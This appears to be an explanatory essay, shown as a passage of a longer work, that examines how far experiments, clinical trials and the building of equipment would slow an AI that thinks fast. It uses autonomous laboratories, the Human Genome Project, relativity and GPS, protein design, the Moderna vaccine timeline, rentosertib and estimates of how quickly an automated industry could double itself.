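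Fei and colleagues report that one of the first 75 samples the agents proposed was successful (1.33%), compared with four of the last 75 (5.33%). These successes are too few to show reliably that the agents were getting better. More persuasively, no sample exceeded a conductivity of 0.1 millisiemens per centimetre before the eighth batch, and several did afterwards.

A laboratory at MIT also found a better material by combining large batches with feedback. Its CRESt system explored more than 900 chemical recipes and ran 3,500 tests in three months, according to MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*. The system found a fuel-cell catalyst that gives 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, though people still did most of the troubleshooting. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes another project, in which a team tested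 30 catalysts side by side in two hours.

### The dispute over A-Lab

The Berkeley system grew out of an earlier one called A-Lab, which became well known in 2023 for a claim that did not hold up. According to Chemistry World, its developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, running 21 experiments a day. Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the reported products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was a new material. They found that A-Lab's automatic analysis of X-ray patterns was unreliable, and that two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds with a more disordered structure than A-Lab had predicted.

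In a later *Author Correction*, the developers Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that they had analysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. So A-Lab made most of its targets, but it did not show that a robot could discover dozens of unknown materials in 17 days.

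The corrected record is still useful evidence about how many rounds of experiments are needed. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that 30 of the 36 compounds came from A-Lab's initial recipes, which it based on published work. Only six needed recipes that A-Lab devised after earlier attempts failed. Most of the successes could therefore have come from a single round in a laboratory with enough furnaces. Calculations had already indicated that the target compounds were likely to be stable, so making them was easier than finding a material with an unusual property.

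### How the Human Genome Project sped up

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, aimed to read the roughly 3 billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA. At the speed of the machines available in 1986, one laboratory would have needed 328 years and 20 laboratories about 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FIRST, YOU NEED THE RIGHT TOOL*. Laboratories could divide the work because different stretches of DNA can be read independently.

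A single DNA reading covers at most about 1,000 bases. One method of joining readings, primer walking, is inherently sequential because researchers use the end of each reading to design the short piece of DNA that starts the next. At 500 bases a reading, a stretch of 100 million bases would take 200,000 rounds from a single starting point.

Shotgun sequencing removes nearly all of this waiting. Researchers break many copies of the DNA into random overlapping pieces, read the pieces in any order and use a computer to work out how they fit together. The public project first divided the genome into larger sections and copied them in bacteria. A rival company, Celera Genomics, applied the method to the whole genome at once.

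Weitzman reports in *The Celera paper* that Celera produced its data in nine months, using 300 machines that together made 175,000 readings a day. One machine would have needed about 128 years to make Celera's 27 million readings. The public project went from 10% to 90% of the genome in 15 months, according to *The Human Genome Sequence Expedition*, with its centres reading about 1,000 bases a second around the clock.

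Working in parallel meant reading much of the DNA several times, because a computer can join random pieces only where they overlap. Celera read 14.8 billion bases, about five times the 2.9 billion it reconstructed. Extra computing also replaced some of the laboratory work, because software worked out the order of the pieces, which primer walking would have supplied directly.

Almost all of the reading happened in the final 15 months, but that burst came after years of preparation, so those months alone greatly understate how long the project took. Inside Precision Medicine describes how research centres had to become sequencing factories. Washington University recruited Elaine Mardis, a specialist in automated sequencing, in 1993 to help it expand.

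### The price of fewer rounds

A fast AI can use more equipment to run fewer rounds of experiments, but it must wait for any equipment that has not yet been built. In the search for the right dose, suppose a laboratory has nine test stations and could build 990 more in 12 weeks. If each test takes one week, the existing stations find the threshold in six weeks, while the full set would take 14 weeks, 12 for building and two for testing. If each test takes ten weeks, the nine stations need 60 weeks, while the full set needs 32, including the 12 for building. Building more equipment makes most sense when tests are slow, as they often are in biology.

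A shared laboratory can shorten the wait for a new user, but someone has to build it first. Carnegie Mellon University has one with over 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet of robotic laboratory space, according to *The convergent laboratory*. A user who needs every instrument at once must wait for other people's experiments to finish or persuade the university to stop them. At Ginkgo's laboratory, heavy use sometimes stretched the 20-hour reactions to as long as 30 hours.

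Parallel searches also use more materials. Finding the dose with 999 stations takes 37 times as many tests as finding it with nine. Smith and colleagues note that most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories comes from chemicals and disposable supplies rather than staff, so faster thinking would do little to reduce this cost directly.

Early batches are also less well chosen, because nobody has seen any results yet. Groves accepted this problem on a much larger scale when he built rival enrichment plants before knowing which would work. In the protein project, GPT-5 used 146 of the 480 plates in the first round, when it had no data. Early in that round, identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40%. Staff traced part of this variation to ingredients that were hard for the robots to dispense accurately or that came out of solution. After they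 changed these ingredients, the typical variation fell to 17%. If the laboratory had been able to run all 146 plates at once, the fault would have affected all of them.

A small trial batch can prevent such waste. Li and Scarlett's method puts only 0.1% of a million tests into the first batch, while the protein project put 30% of its plates into the first round. One trial plate would have added about a day to a six-month project and could have exposed the dispensing problem before anyone prepared the other 145.

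## Can simulation and better reasoning replace experiments?

Better reasoning can replace an experiment when existing data contain the answer. A simulation can replace one when people know the right equations, have enough computing power to solve them and can tell how wrong the result might be. Otherwise people still have to run experiments, though good planning may reduce how many they need.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for replacing experiments in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, whose scenario Kelly attacked. They concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not produce technology a thousand times faster, as Amdahl's law implies, because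 they would have to wait for results. But they argue that a fast mind can also reduce the number of experiments it needs and make the remaining ones quicker.

### Ways to need fewer or faster experiments

Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestions reduce the number of rounds, *n* in the formula *n* × *t* + *L*. Thinking longer about old results may make a new test unnecessary, and one complicated experiment can answer several questions at once. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 mixtures contains a contaminant. A laboratory could number the mixtures in binary and prepare ten pools, one for each digit, putting a drop of each mixture into the pools where its number has a 1. Since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, ten tests run side by side identify the bad mixture. But if two mixtures contain the contaminant, the pattern of positive tests can point to the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares think results that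 are hard to untangle are worth accepting when the extra thinking is easy.

Other suggestions reduce *t*, the time per round. A fast mind might find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick but less reliable tests. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, provided their errors are independent. But if all 25 use mouse cells and the drug acts differently in people, they can all give the same wrong answer.

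Better instruments could also make experiments faster. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a bacterium that an AI could direct by radio signals, without waiting for laboratory staff. Such a bacterium might save a lot of time, but creating it could take many rounds of ordinary experiments.

Finally, a designer can skip a test by building something that works under each of the ten best guesses. DuPont's extra fuel tubes at Hanford overcame the xenon problem in a similar way. The spare capacity has to be the right kind, though, since extra tubes would not have helped with a fault in the cooling system.

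### Relativity, space probes and satellite clocks

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They write that eight years passed before astronomers tested it on new data, by photographing stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. In their view, the wait held up no real progress, because the theory already explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. The orbit turns 43 arcseconds (about 0.012 degrees) more per century than Newton's theory predicts.

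Einstein completed the theory only in 1915, so the eight years must start from 1911, when he used an earlier version to predict how far the Sun would bend starlight. His figure was half the correct one. A German expedition travelled to Russia to check it during the eclipse of August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped the work. Einstein then found the right value through further reasoning, before anyone had measured it. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, although anyone who had relied on the 1911 figure would have been wrong.

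Another of Einstein's predictions, that clocks run slower in stronger gravity, was much harder to test. *Secret Clocks* (Kaiser 2026), a history of relativity and GPS, describes how astronomers argued over measurements of sunlight into the 1930s. The first widely accepted measurement came in 1959–60, when physicists at Harvard used a new nuclear technique to detect a shift of 2.4 parts in 10<sup>15</sup> over a height of 22 metres. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a civilisation with spaceflight could test the prediction with satellite clocks in less than a day. But in 1915 nobody had atomic clocks or rockets that could reach orbit, and developing them took decades.

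Space probes are a good example of careful thinking in place of trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that software engineers release imperfect programs and fix them later, while probe builders spend far longer getting the probe right before launch. The builders also include general-purpose instruments that scientists can use for new experiments after launch. NASA could not rehearse the complete landing of its Curiosity rover because nowhere on Earth has Mars's gravity and thin air. Its engineers relied heavily on simulation, and the rover landed successfully on the first attempt in 2012. But they also had measurements of the Martian atmosphere from earlier missions, and they tested the parachute in a wind tunnel.

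Physical tests also find faults that careful designers miss. In 2018, screws and washers came loose from the James Webb Space Telescope's sunshield cover after a test that imitated the noise of a launch.

The GPS example is partly inaccurate. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the satellites had two clock programs, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. According to Kaiser, the first satellite of the GPS programme, NTS-2, had a correction that controllers could turn on or off from the ground. The satellite did carry two atomic clocks, according to the US Navy's *Stability Analysis of the Cesium Frequency Standard*, but the choice between theories depended on whether the correction was on.

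Relativity predicted that clocks in orbit would gain about 445 parts in a trillion. That is 38 microseconds a day, in which time light travels more than 11 kilometres, so GPS would have been useless for navigation without a correction. After the launch in June 1977, controllers left the correction off to measure the clock's rate, for about 20 days according to the physicist Neil Ashby's *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* (2003), or about 200 days according to Kaiser. The clock gained 442.5 parts in a trillion, within 1% of the prediction, and controllers then turned the correction on.

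The switch let engineers launch without settling the argument. They still ran the experiment, but at a point where it no longer delayed the launch. The method took little effort because there were only two main possibilities. Ashby writes that people were also unsure of the effect's size and even its direction, and if it had been half as large as predicted, neither setting would have been right.

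Knowing the correct theory did not prevent mistakes in using it. The first factory settings for GPS clocks were slightly wrong because someone had left out a term, and managers knew of the error for eight years before the specification changed. Kaiser also describes a batch of receiver chips in which a bug disabled the relativity correction. Better reasoning could have prevented both problems, but it could not have predicted the rates of the rubidium clocks on some satellites, because those rates jump unpredictably during launch. Engineers usually wait until the satellite is in orbit to measure and correct them.

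### Theories that fit the same data

Probability theory gives a precise limit on what old data can decide. For two theories, A and B, Bayes' rule says

P(A given data) / P(B given data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data given A) / P(data given B)].

The left side is the odds of theory A against theory B after seeing the data. It equals the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more probable the data are under A than under B. If the data are equally probable under both, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. More thinking may reveal that the theories predict different results for an existing measurement, as Newton's and Einstein's did for Mercury's orbit. If their predictions match for all existing data, someone has to collect new data.

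The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued this point using an example from Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. titotal replied that the same frames would fit many other explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might simply pull on everything. Watching two apples would not reveal that masses attract each other, because a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than their own gravity does. To measure that attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment and shield it from draughts. titotal's post also includes pictures of an apple and some grass that were generated by computer, so no real gravity acted on either.

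A supporter of Yudkowsky could answer that a good reasoner should favour simple theories, and that general relativity is simple for how much it explains. Favouring simplicity may work well for the basic laws of physics, but it is a poor guide to living cells, which did not evolve to be simple. titotal accepts that an AI could work out physical laws much faster than people did if it had the same information, and that no real AI would be limited to a few frames of video. An AI with access to the scientific literature would already know the laws that govern everyday matter, but it would still lack data on questions nobody has investigated, such as how a new drug affects the liver. The particle physicists in Amodei's example similarly have many theories but too little accelerator data.

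### When can people trust a simulation?

A simulation works out the consequences of its assumptions, so it can't reveal an effect that its makers left out. A simulation of the Hanford reactor that omitted xenon would have shown the reactor running normally. Engineers can check on a computer that a program solves its equations correctly, but they need measurements to check that the equations describe the real object. Kelly was right that people must check a simulated cell against a real one. But once they have tested a simulation under a range of conditions, they can use it thousands of times within that range without repeating the check.

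The stress on a steel beam is easy to simulate. Engineers know the equations, a laptop can solve them quickly, and a builder who knows the answer is accurate to within 20% can allow for the error by making the beam strong enough for twice the expected load.

Chemistry is harder to simulate, even though physicists have known the basic equation since 1926. Storing an exact description of *N* electrons, with only ten grid points in each direction, takes about 10<sup>3*N*</sup> numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons in total, which gives 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead. The computing time for some accurate ones grows roughly as *N*<sup>4</sup>, so a computer 1,000 times as powerful can simulate only about 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time. Without measurements, it is also hard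 to know how large the error is for a new material. Nobody has a complete set of equations for a whole living cell.

Three cases in which computers have replaced many physical tests all depend on earlier measurements.

| Case | Past data | What people still test physically |
|---|---|---|
| Training robots in simulation | The laws of motion, and measurements of the robot's parts | Whether the robot can do the task |
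| Predicting protein structures | About 170,000 measured structures, and many more protein sequences | Whether a new protein binds to its target and does its job |
| Maintaining US nuclear weapons without explosive tests | More than 1,000 nuclear tests before late 1992 | Ageing parts, explosives, and plutonium without a self-sustaining chain reaction |

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The simulation varied details such as friction and the size of the cube so that the hand would learn to cope with whatever the real values were. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of a design that works under many hypotheses. On the hardest scrambles, the real hand succeeded only 20% of the time. Such failures matter less in robotics than in medicine, because a team can test the real hand within minutes and then improve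 the simulation.

In the scenario Kelly mocked, an AI worked out protein folding within hours. AI did eventually learn to predict protein structures, but it relied more on data than on solving the equations of physics. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, learned from structures that thousands of scientists had measured in laboratories over about half a century.

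These models now save much time on design. Biohub, a research organisation, reported in May 2026 that its protein model had taken days rather than months to complete a computer search for molecules that bind to five medical targets. That time did not include laboratory tests of the results. When OpenAI described an earlier protein model in 2025, it warned that computer-only evaluations are often of limited value because better scores may not mean better real-world results.

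Nuclear weapons are the most demanding of these cases. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and developed a programme to maintain its weapons without them. Scientists check their simulations against records of past explosions and new experiments on parts of the process. They also take sample weapons apart to look for signs of ageing. To learn how plutonium ages, they used a proxy test in which they added a more radioactive form of the metal to samples, making them age more than ten times as fast.

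The programme strongly supports the claim that simulation can replace a very important experiment. But the weapons laboratories try to keep replacement parts close to designs tested in earlier explosions, because their simulations are less reliable for designs that differ more from the tested ones. An AI inventing a completely new kind of machine would have no records of earlier tests to check its simulations against.

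### Protein design with GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports how often an AI's protein designs worked in laboratory tests. GPT-6.2 used reasoning and code to design shapes for small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

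The results varied greatly between targets, with 18 successes for one and a single success for another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the overall rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, though that paper used a partly different set of targets. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 versions bound. This rate was probably higher largely because the models started from molecules that already worked.

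The arithmetic is simple if each design has the same chance of success, *h*, and the results are independent. The chance that *k* designs all fail is (1 − *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory therefore needs

*k* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *h*)

designs, rounded up. Suppose it can make and test 96 designs at once, and each batch takes two weeks.

| Success rate (*h*) | Average tests until first success | Tests for a 95% chance of success | Batches | Time |
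|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 32 | 64 weeks |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 4 | 8 weeks |
| 10.9% | 9.2 | 26 | 1 | 2 weeks |
| 19% | 5.3 | 15 | 1 | 2 weeks |
| 70% | 1.4 | 3 | 1 | 2 weeks |

Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10.9% saves more than a year. Raising it further to 70% saves materials but no time, because all the tests already fit into one batch. A better model would still save time on a hard target. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the worst success rate was around 1.6%, and at that rate a laboratory would need about 190 tests, or two batches.

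The success rate doesn't affect how long one test takes. That depends on how fast cells or chemical reactions make the protein and how long the instruments take to measure it. A laboratory might find a faster method, but that would be a separate improvement. Binding is also only one step, and tests of stability, biological activity and safety come later. Even if every design worked, the laboratory would still have to make the protein before anyone could use it.

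## What happens when design takes days and testing takes months?

The biotechnology company Moderna and US government scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine in two days, but people outside trials couldn't get it for another eleven months. Because the design took so little time, those eleven months show what a fast AI would have had to wait for.

The vaccine is a messenger RNA (mRNA) molecule that makes the body's cells produce the virus's spike protein, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The design took only two days because it built on earlier research. The new virus shares more than 70% of its genetic sequence with the SARS virus, and Moderna had already taken nine other vaccines for infectious diseases into clinical trials. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* names such earlier technology as a key reason for the record speed, along with public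 money and very high infection rates.

### The vaccine's timeline

Clinical trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen people, Phase 2 compares doses in a larger group, and Phase 3 tests whether the product works, usually against a placebo. The dates up to the first dose come from Moderna (2020), and the dates of the Phase 3 results and the application come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2020). *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies* dates the start of Phase 3 to 27 July, and *Shooting at a Moving Target* dates the emergency authorisation to 18 December.

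| Dates in 2020 | Days | Step | Main kind of wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January | 2 | From the virus's published sequence to a finished design | Design |
| 13 January to 7 February | 25 | Making the first batch for people | Manufacturing |
| 7 to 24 February | 17 | Testing the batch and shipping it | Manufacturing |
| 24 February to 16 March | 21 | Delivery and preparation, up to the first dose | Review and preparation |
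| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Phase 1, and the start of Phase 2 in May | Biological, mixed with planning and manufacturing |
| 27 July to 7 September | 42 | First Phase 3 volunteers get both doses and build up immunity | Biological |
| 7 September to 7 November | 61 | The first 95 cases of COVID-19 that counted | Infections |
| 7 to 21 November | 14 | More safety follow-up | Biological |
| 21 to 30 November | 9 | Preparing the application | Review and preparation |
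| 30 November to 18 December | 18 | FDA review | Review and preparation |

Up to 250 of the 342 days in the whole process, or 73%, were spent waiting for bodies to respond or for people to catch the virus. The true share is lower, because the 133 days before Phase 3 also included planning a trial of 30,000 people and making the doses for it. The two doses were 28 days apart, and the trial counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second, so each volunteer had a biological wait of 42 days.

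Phase 3 then had to wait for infections. If *N* unvaccinated volunteers each have a chance *r* of falling ill on a given day, the time needed to collect *C* cases among them is roughly

*C* / (*N* × *r*).

Between 7 and 21 November, the placebo group of about 14,000 people had 95 new cases, so *r* was roughly one in 2,000 per day. At that rate, 90 cases take 13 days to accumulate. If the virus were a tenth as common, they would take more than four months. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* describes a worry during 2020 that countries that controlled the virus well would have too few infections to test a vaccine.

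By 7 November, 90 people in the placebo group and five in the vaccine group had fallen ill, an efficacy of 94.5%. Two weeks later the totals were 185 and 11.

### Overlapping the steps

Vaccine development normally takes several years, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Much of the time saved on Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine came from starting each step before the last one had finished. The first version of the Phase 1 protocol in DMID's *mRNA-1273 Clinical Study Report 20-0003* (2024) is dated 14 February 2020, ten days before the vaccine shipped. Moderna was already making vaccine for Phase 2 when the first Phase 1 volunteer got a dose.

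Phase 1 followed its volunteers for 12 months after their second dose. If Moderna had waited for the first volunteer to complete that period, Phase 2 would have started in April 2021 instead of May 2020. An ordinary programme might not have waited that long either, but eleven months is a fair measure of how much running the phases strictly in sequence can delay a vaccine.

Moderna also arranged large-scale production before it knew whether the vaccine worked. By the start of Phase 3, it had contracted Catalent in the United States and ROVI in Spain to fill and package doses, according to Moderna's *Phase 3 study being conducted in collaboration with NIH and BARDA*. Making, testing and shipping the first small batch had taken 42 days, so starting production only after authorisation would have delayed the first doses by about six weeks with the factories ready, and by longer if they still had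 to be prepared.

This speed was expensive. The US government put $4.1 billion into research, development and the advance purchase of 200 million doses, according to HealthDay's *Advisory committee votes to recommend EUA for Moderna vaccine* (2020). The government would have lost most of that money if the vaccine had failed.

Researchers also learned less than they could have. Phase 2 compared doses of 50 and 100 micrograms, but Phase 3 began just two months later, using 100 micrograms. If 50 micrograms protected people equally well, the same factories could have supplied twice as many people. Authorisation then made it hard to keep the placebo group unvaccinated. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes that vaccinating these volunteers made a long-term comparison between the two groups impossible. The blinded part of the trial ended in March 2021, after a median follow-up of 157 days.

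### How much sooner could authorisation have come?

Instant design would have saved two days. Faster thinking could also have shortened the paperwork, but even if the application and the FDA's review had taken no time, authorisation would have come only 29 days sooner in total, making the whole process 1.09 times as fast. The gain is small because thinking took up very little of the total time, a limit described by Amdahl's law.

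A larger Phase 3 trial would have collected cases faster. The number of cases roughly doubled in the two weeks after 7 November, so if it had been growing at the same rate before then, a trial twice as large would have reached 95 cases about 13 days earlier. But authorisation would not have come sooner, because the FDA also required a median of two months' safety follow-up after vaccination (Healio, 2020), which the trial reached only around 19 November. Enrolling people faster would have helped more. If every volunteer had joined on 27 July, the 28 days between doses and the two months of follow-up would have ended on 24 October, four weeks before the actual cut-off. The trial might have needed more volunteers to collect enough cases by then.

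In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to the virus. If exposure infected half of the unvaccinated volunteers, 180 of them would produce 90 infections, as many as the number of cases in the placebo group of 14,000 by 7 November. The trial could finish in about eight weeks, with six weeks for the vaccine to take effect and two to see who became infected.

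Suppose such a trial had begun on 1 June, soon after Phase 2 started. In the table, the application and review take 27 days, as they did in reality.

| Change | Authorisation in 2020 | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| Instant design | 16 December | 2 |
| Instant design, application and review | 19 November | 29 |
| Larger Phase 3, filled no faster | 18 December | 0 |
| Every Phase 3 volunteer enrolled on the first day | 20 November | 28 |
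| Challenge trial, plus two months' safety follow-up in a large group | 25 September | 84 |
| Challenge trial without that follow-up | 23 August | 117 |

If Amodei was counting from the first dose, a challenge trial would barely fit into the two months he thinks approval should have taken. An ordinary Phase 3 trial would have had less than three weeks to count cases in that time.

### Objections to challenge trials

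*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, March 2020) argued that challenge trials might take many months off vaccine licensure, while accepting that volunteers could become severely ill or die. That October, more than 100 scientists and other professionals, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter to the British authorities supporting such trials.

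The main ethical objection was that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. Researchers have run challenge trials for typhoid, but antibiotics can cure it. It was also doubtful whether volunteers could give properly informed consent when so little was known about the disease. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, added that the benefit to society must be expected, not merely possible. This objection is serious because production was slow. Moderna did not ship its 100 millionth dose to the US government until late March 2021, so authorisation in September would have helped far fewer people at first than the 84 days suggest, unless the factories had also been ready sooner.

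A small trial provides little evidence about rare side effects. If none of *n* people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is one in 60 for 180 vaccinated volunteers and one in 5,000 for the roughly 15,000 people vaccinated in Phase 3. Results from healthy young volunteers may also not apply to the people most at risk. In Phase 3, efficacy was 95.6% in adults under 65 and 86.4% in older people, but there were too few cases among the older volunteers to be sure the difference was real.

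The trials also took a long time to prepare. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* reports that the UK government's vaccine task force commissioned a group to develop a trial in early 2020. *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform* describes the study, which began in March 2021 with volunteers aged 18 to 30. Several vaccines were already in use by then. Starting on 1 June 2020 would have required a suitable virus strain, a safe dose and isolation rooms within five months. Planners could have prepared the rooms and procedures before the pandemic, but not the virus.

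### A drug found with AI

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Software from Insilico Medicine picked out the protein TNIK as a target, then helped design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024). Insilico says this stage usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved 12 to 30 months.

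The later dates come from Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) and *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) is the source for the company's plans.

| Step | Dates | Months | Treatment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 2019 to February 2021 | 18 | None |
| Animal and safety studies | February to November 2021 | 9 | None |
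| Trial of a tiny dose in eight people | November 2021 to February 2022 | 3 | One dose |
| Phase 1 and preparation for Phase 2a | February 2022 to spring 2023 | 14 to 16 | Up to 7 days |
| Phase 2a | Spring 2023 to August 2024 | 14 to 16 | 12 weeks |
| Gap before Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 | None |
| Phase 3, up to first results | September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) | 39 | 52 weeks |
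| Application and review | December 2029 to September 2030 (planned) | 9 | None |

Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* dates the start of Phase 2a to June 2023, but another of the company's accounts dates it to April. The trial enrolled 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose had gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo had lost 20. These results are encouraging, but each of the two groups had fewer than 20 people.

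Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 dose of rentosertib on 9 September 2026. Proffitt reports that the company's timeline has approval by September 2030. The drug would then have taken about eleven years from start to finish. Ren and colleagues say drug development can take over a decade, so the total would look fairly ordinary even with a very fast start. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Finding the candidate instantly would have made the whole project only about 1.16 times as fast.

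But most of this delay isn't biological. Treatment lasts one week in Phase 1, 12 weeks in Phase 2a and 52 weeks in Phase 3, which together make up 15 of the 103 months between the start of Phase 1 and the planned approval. Much of the remaining time is spent finding patients. Phase 3 needs 320, and Insilico expects to take 26 months to enrol them at about 50 sites, or one patient per site every four months. With 200 sites recruiting at the same rate, enrolment would take six and a half months. The disease is rare, but the incidence that Ren and colleagues quote implies about 23,000 new cases a year in the United States alone.

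A sponsor with Moderna's budget might also have avoided much of the 25-month gap by preparing Phase 3 while Phase 2a was running, at the risk of wasting the money spent on preparation if Phase 2a failed. Rentosertib's development supports Kelly's view that experiments delay a fast thinker, but it also suggests that money and organisation could remove several years of that delay.

### Skipping the trials

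Trials protect patients and satisfy regulators. Someone who cared about neither could have started injecting people with Moderna's vaccine on 7 February 2020, 27 days after China shared the virus's sequence. The design hardly needed improving, since the FDA later authorised the version finalised on 13 January.

Nobody knew that in February, though. CureVac, a German company, also made an mRNA vaccine against the spike protein, and it was only 48% effective in its main trial, partly because it faced newer variants. An actor that skipped the trials would have had to bet on one design or produce several, and either way would have needed factories to make enough doses. It could have learned quickly from the people it treated, without waiting for approval or consent, but it would still have had to wait to see how they fared.

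Adding patients to a trial increases its throughput without changing its latency, which matters most for slow effects. Treating 10,000 people for a year gives 10,000 person-years of data, as many as treating 1,000 people for ten years, but the one-year trial cannot reveal a harm that appears only in the fifth year.

An early sign that reliably predicts the later result can shorten this wait. In the Moderna trial, researchers took blood from volunteers four weeks after the second dose to find out which antibody levels were associated with protection. Developers of a later vaccine can use such levels instead of waiting for thousands of people to be exposed. In the rentosertib trial, changes in certain blood proteins correlated with changes in lung function after 12 weeks. A fast AI might be very good at finding such signs in old data. For a new kind of drug, however, someone has to follow the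 first patients long enough to show that the early sign predicts what happens to them.

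## How quickly could a fully automated industry double itself?

With today's production methods, an industry run entirely by AI and robots could probably double in about a year. Redesigned methods might cut that to between four and eight months, and some writers expect doubling times to eventually fall to weeks or days. These figures apply to an industry that already has the right mix of mines, mills and factories, which today's economy would need some years to reach.

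A shortage of workers limits how fast an ordinary economy can grow. A country could build twice as many factories, but it wouldn't have enough people to run them. If robots did the work, factories could make more robots as well. Growth would then depend on how fast machines and buildings could produce more of themselves, which is called the self-reproduction rate.

The estimates below give this rate as a continuous growth rate, *g*, so the doubling time is ln 2 / *g*. For example, a rate of 0.79 a year means doubling in 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months.

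### Two quick estimates

The simplest approach compares the value of factories with the value of what they make. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, does this for American manufacturing, which in 2022 used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value added (the value of its output minus what it bought from other firms). Dividing the first figure by the second gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years. The published page prints billions instead of trillions and inverts the ratio in its formula, which would give the yearly growth rate, 0.48, instead of the doubling time.

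The 2.1-year figure is how long the existing factories alone would take to make as much capital as they already have. If every new machine immediately helped make more, doubling would take ln 2 / 0.48, or 1.4 years. If 8% of the capital also wore out each year, doubling would take 1.7 years.

Forethought starts from a doubling time of two years. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, so doubling could take longer. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Forethought's final estimate is about a year or less. The gain from management is the largest adjustment, and the evidence for it is weak because it comes from comparing average workers and firms with the best ones. The estimate also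 covers only manufacturing. A new car plant needs cement, ore and electricity, and the $5.4 trillion doesn't include the quarries, mines and power stations that supply them.

Forethought's second estimate is the time a robot would take to earn the price of another robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gets six months from a similar calculation, and adds that outside investors could make the number of robots grow faster than their earnings alone would allow. Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000 and estimates six weeks.

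Forethought gives two reasons why the real doubling time would be longer than five months. First, robot makers spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, each year's production would need far more new factory space, raising the factory cost per robot to about ten times today's level. Second, new factories would have to open within weeks instead of one to two years, which would be very expensive if it were possible. Both problems fade at a doubling time of around two years, so Forethought lengthens its estimate to one to two years. It then shortens the estimate to about one year, because AI would replace the human thinking that now goes into a robot's price.

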